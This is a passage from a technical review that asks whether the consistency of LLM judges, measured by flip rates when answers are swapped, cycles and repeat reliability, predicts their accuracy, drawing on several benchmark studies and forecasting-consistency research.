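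Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families and found that the larger one generally produced fewer contradictory triples. They conclude that such contradictions mainly vary with model size.

But capability can't fully explain how consistent a judge is. In Sage, the small Qwen3-4B contradicts itself less than GPT-5-Chat on both sets of answers, and less than Qwen3-30B, a larger model from its own family. Error rates would be most informative for these judges. If Qwen3-4B were also more accurate than GPT-5-Chat, Sage would have detected something that a general leaderboard misses, but if it were less accurate, Sage's ranking would favor the wrong judge. Feng and colleagues published no error rates for individual judges, so readers can't tell which is true.

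Varying the prompt while keeping the model the same also takes capability out of the comparison. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* reports results for GPT-4 with nine prompting methods on the adversarial pairs. Error rates ranged from 17.2% to 26.9% and flip rates from 3.2% to 17.0%. The Spearman correlation between error rate and flip rate, calculated from the published figures, is 0.03. Two of the methods reduce flips by design, because they ask the model to reconcile its verdicts from the two orders. Without those two, the correlation is zero. Nine prompts are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results show no sign of a correlation near 0.8.

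### Flips are themselves errors

Part of the correlation would exist even if consistent judges were no better at spotting the right answer. The standard LLMBar procedure shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages its accuracy over the two. Without ties, the error rate is f/2 + (1 − f)c, as shown earlier, where f is the flip rate and c is the error rate on steady pairs. Suppose two judges are both wrong on 20% of steady pairs, but one flips on 10% of all pairs and the other on 50%. Their error rates are 23% and 35%, solely because their flip rates differ.

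If judges that flip often on Sage also flip often on LLMBar, IPI will therefore correlate with the error rate even if it is unrelated to c. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they ran LLMBar in both orders, but the expected error rate is the same with a single order chosen at random, because a judge then gets half its flipped pairs wrong on average.

This is legitimate, since flips are real errors and making fewer of them improves a judge. But only c needs a proxy, and the study doesn't report how IPI correlates with c.

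On the adversarial pairs, c can account for most of the errors. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had an error rate of 26.9% and a flip rate of 11.0%, so flips contributed 5.5 percentage points and steady pairs the other 21.4. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* also tested SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl, a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Its flip rate was 11.2%, so by that measure alone it would seem about as good as GPT-4, but its error rate was 68.9%.

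### Choosing among judges

Many users just want to pick a good judge from a list of models. They can do that with a reliable ranking, without knowing any judge's error rate. The common-cause objection is much weaker for this purpose, because if capability makes a judge both consistent and accurate, the more consistent judge will usually be the more accurate one.

Sage's scores are stable enough to rank judges. Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models ten times each, and the reported variances imply that IPI typically moved by less than 0.003 from run to run. Qwen3-4B's IPI on Sage-Hard stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 when the temperature changed from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores vary much more widely across the thirteen judges, from 0.250 to 0.573 on Sage-Hard.

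The judges' ranking also stays fairly similar when the answers change. The published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between the judges' IPI on Sage-Easy and on Sage-Hard. The correlation between IPI and the error rate on RewardBench 2 is also 0.89. IPI therefore tracks errors on a labeled benchmark about as closely as it tracks flips on a second set of answers to the same questions, which is a good result for a method that uses no labels.

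Feng and colleagues report that a full run costs less than $7 with a cheap commercial model. They estimate that human experts would need 100 days and about $82,000 to make the same comparisons.

The Sage study includes one practical test of Sage as a selection tool, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a system that ranks models by having a judge compare their answers with a baseline. Judges with lower IPI tended to give the ranked models' ratings narrower confidence intervals, with a correlation of 0.64. Narrower intervals mean more precise ratings, but those ratings could still be wrong. This result therefore supports Sage as a measure of stability, and the evidence on accuracy has to come from the other two benchmarks.

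A user could rely on Sage to choose between two judges by picking the more consistent one. If consistency and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between them means that this user would pick the more accurate of two randomly chosen judges about 80% of the time. The figure is about 86% for a correlation of 0.89, and about 65% for 0.45, the bottom of the confidence interval for LLMBar.

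Choosing a judge by its consistency is less reliable when the candidates have similar scores. On Sage-Hard, Qwen3-30B is slightly more consistent than Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, with an IPI of 0.413 against 0.415. On Sage-Easy it is clearly less consistent, at 0.162 against 0.133, so the choice between them depends on which answers the user tested.

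## Does inconsistency track error rate in other groups of judges?

Unlike Feng and colleagues, Norman and colleagues published error rates for each judge, so readers can see which judges break the pattern. They tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. These were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with labels from human experts), JudgeBench (350 pairs), and RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2 (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer).

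The researchers measured accuracy from one verdict per pair by each judge. They measured repeat reliability and flip rate in separate runs on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, where 17 of the judges compared every pair three to five times in both orders. They set the temperature to 0 throughout and switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the same models might behave differently when they reason at length.

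### Repeating the same mistake

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the 17 judges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench and 0.979 on JudgeBench. Alpha is 1 when repeated verdicts always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest error rate of all 21 judges on JudgeBench, at 35.5%.

The judge's flip rate on JudgeBench was 36.7%. One of the two verdicts in each flip must be wrong, so at least 18% of its verdicts in those runs were wrong. Repeating the prompt doesn't expose these errors, because the same answer stays in the favored slot.

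Norman and colleagues also score position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts that one position wins across both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.192 on MT-Bench, which means that the position won either 69% or 31% of verdicts. Without ties, either figure would require flips on at least 38% of pairs, because a pair with no flip gives each position one win. The flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%. Ties may explain the gap. Every tie lowers a position's share of wins even when the judge has no bias, so the flip rate seems the safer measure.

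Across all 17 judges, the Spearman correlation between low repeat reliability and error rate, calculated from the published figures, is 0.35 on JudgeBench and about zero on MT-Bench. Excluding one judge, Qwen 3 8B, raises the JudgeBench correlation to 0.62. Repeat reliability is therefore somewhat informative about the other 16 judges' error rates on JudgeBench, but a user without labels can't tell which judge is the exception. On MT-Bench, the two judges with the highest repeat reliability, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked 15th and 14th out of 17 in accuracy.

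A stronger model doesn't necessarily repeat its verdicts more often, either. According to *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts on repeated prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model from the same developer running on the same infrastructure, changed 5–10%.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar mismatch between two small judges that gave scores instead of comparing pairs. A tiny instruction-tuned GPT-2 model wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

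| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent with itself than Qwen but agreed less with people. The 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap widely (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49), so Qwen's advantage on that measure could be chance. The difference in average distance is much clearer, but LLaMA's tendency to give high scores probably accounts for a lot of it. That tendency doesn't matter in a pairwise comparison, because adding 23 points to every score would leave every preference unchanged.

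Which judge agrees better with humans also depends on the task. Qwen's scores correlated better with human scores in mathematics (0.51 against 0.03), while LLaMA's did in instruction following (0.46 against 0.15). Comparing two judges can also only show that an exception exists, because any correlation calculated from two judges with different scores is 1 or −1.

### Flip rate and error rate in 17 judges

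The flip rate tracks the error rate much better than repeat reliability does. Its Spearman correlation with the error rate is 0.89 on JudgeBench, with a rough 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.96, and 0.84 on MT-Bench. The error rate here is 1 minus exact match, where exact match is the share of verdicts that agree with the label. The next table shows eight of the judges on JudgeBench. Its last column, c, is the error rate on steady pairs, calculated from the published figures as explained below.

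| Judge | Repeat reliability | Flip rate | Error rate | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.929 | 8.5% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.878 | 18.8% | 20.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.868 | 19.6% | 30.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 33.6% | 28.0% |
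| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 35.5% | 27.1% |

Among the 136 pairs that can be formed from the 17 judges, the judge that flipped less on JudgeBench also made fewer errors in 116 (85%). That share is about what a user would expect from the Sage correlation of 0.89 on RewardBench 2.

The exceptions can be large. GPT-5.4 flipped on fewer pairs than MiniMax M2.7 but made more errors. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had nearly the same flip rate, but their error rates differed by almost ten percentage points.

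The flip rate is a poor estimate of the error rate itself. On JudgeBench, half the flip rate ranged from 25% of the measured error rate (Claude Opus 4.6) to 59% (MiniMax M2.7), with a median of 44%. The earlier formula, which assumes independent errors, gives higher estimates, but they are still too low for all 17 judges. It comes closest for GPT-4o-mini, with an estimate of 25% against a measured 32%. For GPT-5.4 it gives 5.6%, less than a third of the measured rate. These judges must therefore make many errors that persist when the answers swap places.

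The measured error rate depends on whether ties are counted, and exact match leaves out pairs labeled as ties. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match on MT-Bench was 84.9%, and its kappa was 0.511. If chance agreement is about a third, as they assume for that benchmark, that kappa means the judge matched about 67% of the labels. Its error rate would then be about 33% with ties included, compared with 15% without them.

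Most of the gap between exact match and kappa probably comes from pairs that one measure includes and the other leaves out. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the main reason, because correcting the 84.9% exact match for chance agreement of one third still gives a kappa of 0.77. The choice of measure hardly affects the ranking of the judges. Using low kappa instead of the error rate, the correlation with flip rate is still 0.89 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on MT-Bench.

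### Taking the flips out of the error rate

To remove the built-in part of the correlation, which comes from flips being errors themselves, we can solve the earlier identity, error rate = f/2 + (1 − f)c, for c:

c = (error rate − f/2) / (1 − f).

For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, this gives (35.5% − 18.35%) / 63.3%, or about 27%. Across the 17 judges, c ranges from 2.7% to 28%, and its Spearman correlation with the flip rate is 0.78, with a rough interval of 0.48 to 0.92. On this benchmark, judges that flipped more also tended to be wrong more often when they didn't flip, which is the correlation missing from the Sage study.

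The formula doesn't create the correlation. As long as the error rate is below 50%, overestimating the flip rate lowers the calculated c, so random mistakes in measuring flips would tend to lower the correlation. A bigger concern is that three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have both the lowest flip rates and the lowest values of c. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.61.

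The values of c are also approximate, because accuracy and flips come from separate runs. The identity is exact only when both come from the same verdicts and the error rate is the average over both orders. JudgeBench accuracy came from one verdict per pair, with no random ordering of the answers. If the correct answer appears more often in the slot a judge favors, this procedure overstates the judge's accuracy.

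Shaik and colleagues measured accuracy separately on steady pairs and on pairs that flipped. Their four small open-weight judges matched the JudgeBench labels on 60–69% of steady pairs, so c was between 31% and 40%. On pairs that flipped, the verdict in the original order was right 47–51% of the time. This is close to the 50% that the identity assumes, which suggests that using a single order did little harm, at least for these judges.

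On MT-Bench, the same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.37 between flip rate and c. The rough interval runs from −0.73 to 0.13, so the true correlation could be zero, but the data show no sign of the positive link found on JudgeBench. The 17 judges' error rates on MT-Bench differ by only 6.3 percentage points, while the values for half of each judge's flip rate differ by 7.7 points. Flips alone could therefore produce the whole correlation of 0.84 on MT-Bench.

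Ties make the MT-Bench values of c less trustworthy than the JudgeBench ones. The flip rate covers all pairs, while exact match excludes pairs with a tied label. If judges flip more often on tied pairs, the formula subtracts too many flips, especially for the judges that flip most, which could turn a weak positive correlation into a negative one. MT-Bench labels, unlike JudgeBench labels, also record preferences on which two experts can reasonably differ. A steady verdict that counts as an error may therefore reflect a difference in taste, and there's less reason to expect consistent judges to make fewer errors of this kind.

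### Flips on one benchmark, errors on another

Sage measured flips on one set of answers and errors on another. The 17 judges can be tested the same way, because RewardBench provided error rates for them but no flip rates. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from the published figures.

| Flip rate from | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on MT-Bench | Errors on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
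| JudgeBench | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The 0.88 is almost the same as the Sage study's correlation on RewardBench 2. The judges' error rates on JudgeBench, which require labels to measure, have a correlation of 0.85 with their error rates on RewardBench. So swapping the answers on JudgeBench would have been about as useful for ranking these judges on RewardBench as scoring them against the JudgeBench labels. This is the strongest evidence for the proxy in the study's data.

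The weakest figure in the table, 0.55, comes from predicting errors on JudgeBench from flips on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, flipped on only 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa, but on JudgeBench it flipped on 25.3% and ranked 20th. Because its consistency and accuracy fell together, a user could have detected the problem with a swap test on the harder JudgeBench pairs, though not with one on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues found that 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, which limits how well any single score, whether or not it uses labels, can rank judges for every purpose.

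Models that answer multiple-choice questions provide similar evidence. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. If a model sees each K-option question in K orders, it must be wrong at least once on any question where its answer changes, so the share of these questions can't exceed K times the error rate. With two options, the flip rate is at most twice the error rate, which is equivalent to the half-of-flips rule.

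This cap could produce a correlation by itself, so the study also looked at four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where the cap is 100% and has no effect. The correlation between flip rate and accuracy was still −0.88. It was between −0.89 and −0.98 when accuracy came from questions, benchmarks or orderings that the flip rate didn't use. As with the Sage correlations, using separate questions doesn't entirely remove the built-in part of the correlation.

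Differences in capability could explain the results from the 17 judges, if capability drives both consistency and accuracy. Those differences are smaller among the ten judges in Norman and colleagues' newest group, which contains frontier models and recent open-weight systems. For these ten, the correlation on JudgeBench is 0.84 between flip rate and error rate, and 0.72 between flip rate and c. But the group includes both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, so capability still varies a lot within it.

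### Inferring reliability without labels

Some methods use the verdicts of several judges to estimate how reliable each one is. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, introduced a method of this kind called BT-sigma and applied it to eight open-weight judges with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Like *OSCAR*, it adds a sensitivity for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, written here as 1/σₖ for judge k:

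P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((a − b)/σₖ)).

The strengths a and b are the same for every judge. The method fits the strengths and the values of σ together, using only the judges' stated probabilities, and treats 1/σ as a measure of reliability.

Before fitting the model, the researchers average each judge's probabilities over both orders. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only a 10% chance when B comes first. The averaged probability for A is (90% + 10%) / 2, or 50%. A judge with strong position bias therefore looks undecided, and the method assigns it low reliability.

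On SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, the judges' inferred reliability had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with their performance. On Topical-Chat, with 60 conversations and six possible replies to each, the correlation was 0.67. Performance here means how well a judge's ranking of the texts matched human ratings, not its error rate on individual pairs.

These figures are very imprecise because they come from only eight judges. The rough 95% interval is 0.04 to 0.95 for SummEval and includes zero for Topical-Chat. One very weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B, may also contribute a lot to the correlation. Its SummEval rankings had an average correlation of 0.18 with human ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the other seven judges.

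Inferred reliability correlated even more strongly with freedom from cycles, at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. The cycle rates probably include flips, so these correlations may not mean that cycles are more informative here than in the Sage study. The average cycle rate for engagingness on Topical-Chat was 44%, but with one verdict per pair, six replies can produce at most eight cycles in 20 triples, or 40%. The average could exceed this limit if the count used the separate verdicts from both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer would then produce a cycle in each direction for every triple.

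BT-sigma's estimate of a judge's reliability also depends on how well the judge agrees with the others. The method fits one set of strengths to all the judges' comparisons, so a judge that disagrees with the resulting ranking gets a lower reliability even if it never contradicts itself. It can't distinguish a consistent majority that is right from one that shares a bias, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias, for example a preference for long answers, can persist in the result.

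### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasts about related events can contradict one another, as verdicts can, and the outcomes eventually show which forecasts were accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

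The researchers used 242 questions from prediction sites and 1,000 questions that a model generated from news articles. They wrote related questions for ten kinds of consistency check, and scored each contradiction by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from betting against the forecasts. The table shows how this score correlated with the Brier score across forecasters for three of the checks and for all ten together.

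| Check | Requirement | Prediction sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for the same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Negation and paraphrase are the closest to a swap test, because they present the same question in two forms. They worked moderately well on one set of questions and badly on the other. A forecaster can pass both by answering 50% to everything, but that strategy fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%. The comparison suggests that a consistency check is more informative when a simple strategy can't pass it. A judge can pass a swap test with a simple strategy too, by always picking the longer answer.

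With ten checks and two sets of questions, some high correlations would appear by chance, so the figures for all ten checks together are a fairer summary than the 0.92. Measuring contradictions by how surprising they would be if they came from random sampling gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25 because very bad forecasters would have made the relationship look stronger.

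Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated 0.55 with the Brier score on questions from prediction sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with the Brier score on both sets, whichever measure was used. This could mean that consistency adds information beyond capability, but MMLU is a rough measure of capability, and the Brier score also depends on how recent a model's training data is.

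A stricter test is to change the consistency of one forecaster while keeping the underlying model fixed. Paleka and colleagues did this by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved.

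Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several such ways of adjusting a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched for news. For each of 1,587 test questions, they generated related questions whose probabilities had to be consistent.

| Adjustment | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
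| Use a language model without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs on the same question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Train a model to reconcile forecasts from their reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |

A nesting contradiction occurs when a forecaster gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, for example by rating a win by at least 5% as more likely than a win by at least 1%. Two of the adjustments removed every such contradiction, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The two largest gains in accuracy came from methods that left some contradictions in place. The best method also had access to the reasoning behind each forecast. Without this reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of its benefit came from information that the contradictory probabilities don't contain.

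Together with the correlations, these experiments favor the common-cause explanation. Consistency is a sign of the abilities that also produce accuracy when nobody has adjusted the forecasters, but it is only a weak sign once someone has edited the forecasts to be consistent.

Simple consistency checks can also become too easy to separate strong models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether forecasts for nested events and mutually exclusive events were consistent, and found that most models did extremely well. But results vary with the setup. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule by more than a small tolerance on over half the question pairs.

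Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between models' consistency under paraphrasing and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This makes sense because a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it however the question is worded.

### Consistency as a measure of the judge's own answers

In a fourth line of research, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models act as judges and found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between their consistency and their Elo scores. These scores are ratings based on wins and losses in human votes on Chatbot Arena, and they measure how much people like a model's own answers. The study didn't measure how often each model was right as a judge, so the correlation isn't evidence about judging accuracy.

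Its measure of consistency is also different from a flip rate. The judges compared answers from 35 systems in 140 matchups, each with at least 20 questions. If p is the share of questions on which a judge prefers one system in a matchup to the other, counting ties as half, then

consistency = 1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p)).

The score is 1 if the judge always prefers the same system in each matchup and 0 if it splits its preferences evenly. But different questions can have different correct winners. If one system gives the better answer to 60% of the questions, a perfect judge has p = 0.6 and a score of only 0.04 for that matchup. A judge that always chose this system, perhaps for its longer answers, would score 1 and be wrong on 40% of the questions.

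The measure works best when the systems in a matchup differ greatly in quality, since a good judge should then prefer the stronger one nearly every time. Ramaswamy and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.88 when they used only the ten matchups with the largest gaps in Elo score. Choosing those matchups requires some idea of how good the systems are, which here came from human votes.

The correlation was also much lower among similar models. When the researchers divided the 24 models into three clusters, it was 0.74 for the weakest cluster, 0.76 for the middle one and 0.12 for the strongest. The flip rates of Norman and colleagues don't show the same drop. Among the eight most accurate of their 17 judges on JudgeBench, the Spearman correlation between flip rate and error rate is 0.79, although eight judges are too few to rule out a much weaker relationship.

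## Are inconsistent verdicts the wrong ones, or only the close ones?

A swap test shows which of a judge's verdicts change when the order of the pair is reversed, so a user might discard those pairs and trust the rest. How safe that is depends on how often a wrong verdict stays the same after the swap.

### How accurate are steady verdicts?

Suppose again that errors are independent and every verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong. The judge is then right in both orders on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and wrong in both on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and it flips on the other 32%. On pairs where its verdict stays the same, it is right 94% of the time (64 of every 68). Exactly half the verdicts on flipped pairs are right, as long as no labels are ties.

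Discarding the flipped pairs would therefore raise this judge's accuracy from 80% to 94% on the pairs that remain. A weaker judge would gain less. With an error rate of 40%, its accuracy would rise only from 60% to 69%.

A shared bias leaves more errors undetected because it pushes both verdicts on a pair toward the same wrong answer. Suppose that on 10% of pairs the worse answer is longer and the judge always picks it, while on the other 90% it makes independent errors 10% of the time. Its error rate is 19%. It flips on 16.2% of pairs and is wrong in both orders on 10.9%, so 87% of its consistent verdicts are right. If all its errors were independent, at the same error rate, 95% would be right. More than half of its errors are on pairs it gets wrong in both orders, and nearly all of those come from the bias.

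A preference for length can be strong even when the difference in length is small. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths of their summaries, the longer one won about 74% of the comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Once they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the longer summaries may really have been better, so these percentages aren't error rates.

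Steady errors don't always indicate a bias, since a judge can also be wrong twice by chance on a hard pair. If the judge has a probability e of being wrong on a pair in either order, it is wrong in both with probability e² and flips with probability 2e(1 − e). When e is at most 50%, e² is no larger than e(1 − e). So if that holds for every pair, the share of pairs the judge gets wrong in both orders should be at most half its flip rate, apart from sampling error. Chance errors on hard pairs can't explain a larger share. The limit also holds with position bias, provided the judge's average error over the two orders is at most 50% on every pair.

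Qwen3-4B, one of the small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested on JudgeBench, breaks the rule. It flipped on 31.5% of pairs, almost exactly what independent errors at a 20% rate would produce. With independent errors, about 94% of its steady verdicts would have been right, but the actual figure was no more than 69%, the highest for any of their four judges. Qwen3-4B was therefore wrong in both orders on at least 21% of all pairs, while half its flip rate is only 16%. In some of these pairs, something about the wrong answer must have led the judge to choose it in either position.

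### Relevance judgments

Steady verdicts were much more accurate in a study of search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models which of two passages better answered a query. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 editions of the TREC Deep Learning Track, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors graded each passage from 0 to 3. The researchers sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and took 20 pairs from each combination of two groups, so every pair had a preferred passage. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. If a model's choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie.

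The table shows the results for 2019. The last column is half the flip rate plus the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Flipped | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Steady pairs right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 50.4% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 57.6% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 26.4% |
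| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 56.5% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 25.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 50.6% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 26.7% |

Over both years, Yu and colleagues report flips on 24% to 45% of pairs. (The 24%, for Llama in 2020, is probably a misprint for 30%, because that row's published shares add up to only 94%.) Consistent accuracy, which counts a flip as a failure, was 50–61%. Accuracy without the flipped pairs was 85–93%.

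Half the flip rate is 59% to 85% of these judges' error rates, so the swap test finds most of their mistakes. But you can't tell from the flip rate which judge is better. Qwen flipped most often in 2019, yet its error rate was about the same as the others' and its consistent verdicts were the most accurate.

On these data, the independent-error model overestimates the accuracy of Llama's steady verdicts and underestimates that of Qwen's. Given Llama's flip rate, it predicts that 94% of steady verdicts will be right, but only 85% were. For Qwen it predicts 78%, but 93% were right. A strong position bias would explain Qwen's result, because it produces many flips without pushing both verdicts on a pair toward the same passage.

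### Agreement between orders as a warning sign

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a flip identifies wrong verdicts. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher trust score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

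With independent errors, a right verdict belongs to a steady pair with probability 1 − e, because the judge must also be right in the other order. A wrong verdict belongs to a steady pair with probability e. For a signal with only two values, the AUROC is

1/2 + ((1 − e) − e)/2 = 1 − e,

which is simply the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 80% of the time should have an AUROC of 0.80.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how well agreement between the two orders predicts that a verdict is correct. It tested four open-weight judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs without tied labels from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.77. In all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, it was 0.05 to 0.17 below the judge's accuracy, so wrong verdicts stayed the same after the swap more often than they would have if errors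 were independent.

Badshah and colleagues got better results by averaging the probabilities that the judge assigned in the two orders, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.82. The average distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one, which comparing the two verdicts can't do. The probability behind a single verdict, with no swap, scored 0.66 to 0.80, so it was about as good a warning of error as a flip between orders. The judge's confidence as stated in words was no better than chance, at 0.45 to 0.50.

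Even when several warning signs are combined, many wrong verdicts go unflagged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) assigns a risk score to each majority vote by a panel of judges. The score rises if the vote was close, if individual judges' probabilities didn't fit the pattern of the others, or, where the data were available, if the verdicts changed with the order or the rubric. Across five benchmarks, 19% to 37% of the votes were wrong, as were 6% to 24% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

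### Do flips mark close pairs?

A flip might mean that the two answers are nearly equal, so the error may matter little. Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), in which a model compared pairs of scientific papers, also found more consistent judgments when the gap in review scores was larger, but the effect was weak. The researchers had deliberately chosen papers of very different quality, so there were few close pairs in which a stronger effect could appear.

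Flips can also be common on pairs that aren't close. The four judges in the study by Yu and colleagues flipped on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a best passage with an unacceptable one. The researchers interpret a flip as the judge treating the two passages as equally relevant. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that in about 75% of flips, the judge gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, even though the two choices were opposite.

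If a judge's verdicts flipped mainly on pairs that were close for it, a small gap between the scores it gives its two possible verdicts should predict the flips. Shaik and colleagues tested this using only the original order. The gap predicted flips fairly well for Qwen3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.74, but barely better than chance for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.52. A classifier using the models' internal activations just before the verdict did better for every judge, at 0.62 to 0.85. The activations can therefore partly show that a verdict depends on order, even when the score gap is large.

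Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they used the similarity of two summaries as a rough measure of how close they were in quality. On a scale where identical texts score 1, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and steady pairs 0.868. Pairs that the judges called equal in both orders were more clearly similar, at 0.893 against 0.865 for pairs with a winner in each order. The negligible difference between flipped and steady pairs is weak evidence against the idea that flips mark close pairs, because similarly worded summaries can differ in quality. A single word can make one of them false. Nearly all the pairs were also very similar, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges relied on position because they had little else to distinguish the summaries.

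What counts as close also depends on the judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare the answers of three models at a time, averaging each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contradicted one another on 4.0% of questions when the three models differed greatly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in ability, and on more than 96% of questions at least one of its preferences changed with the order. A contradiction from GPT-4-Turbo was therefore some evidence that the answers were close, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradictions mostly reflected the judge itself.

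### Cycles among summaries

Cycles could also show which texts a judge gets wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on SummEval, using eight summaries of each of 30 articles. The judges compared every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. These comparisons account for all the calls, so there was no separate run in the opposite order, and the study measures cycles but not flips.

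Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one, depending on the judge and criterion. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is more widespread than the low overall rate suggests. Each article has eight summaries, which make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles. If 2% of triples were cycles, scattered at random, an article would have 1.1 on average and about two-thirds of articles would have at least one.

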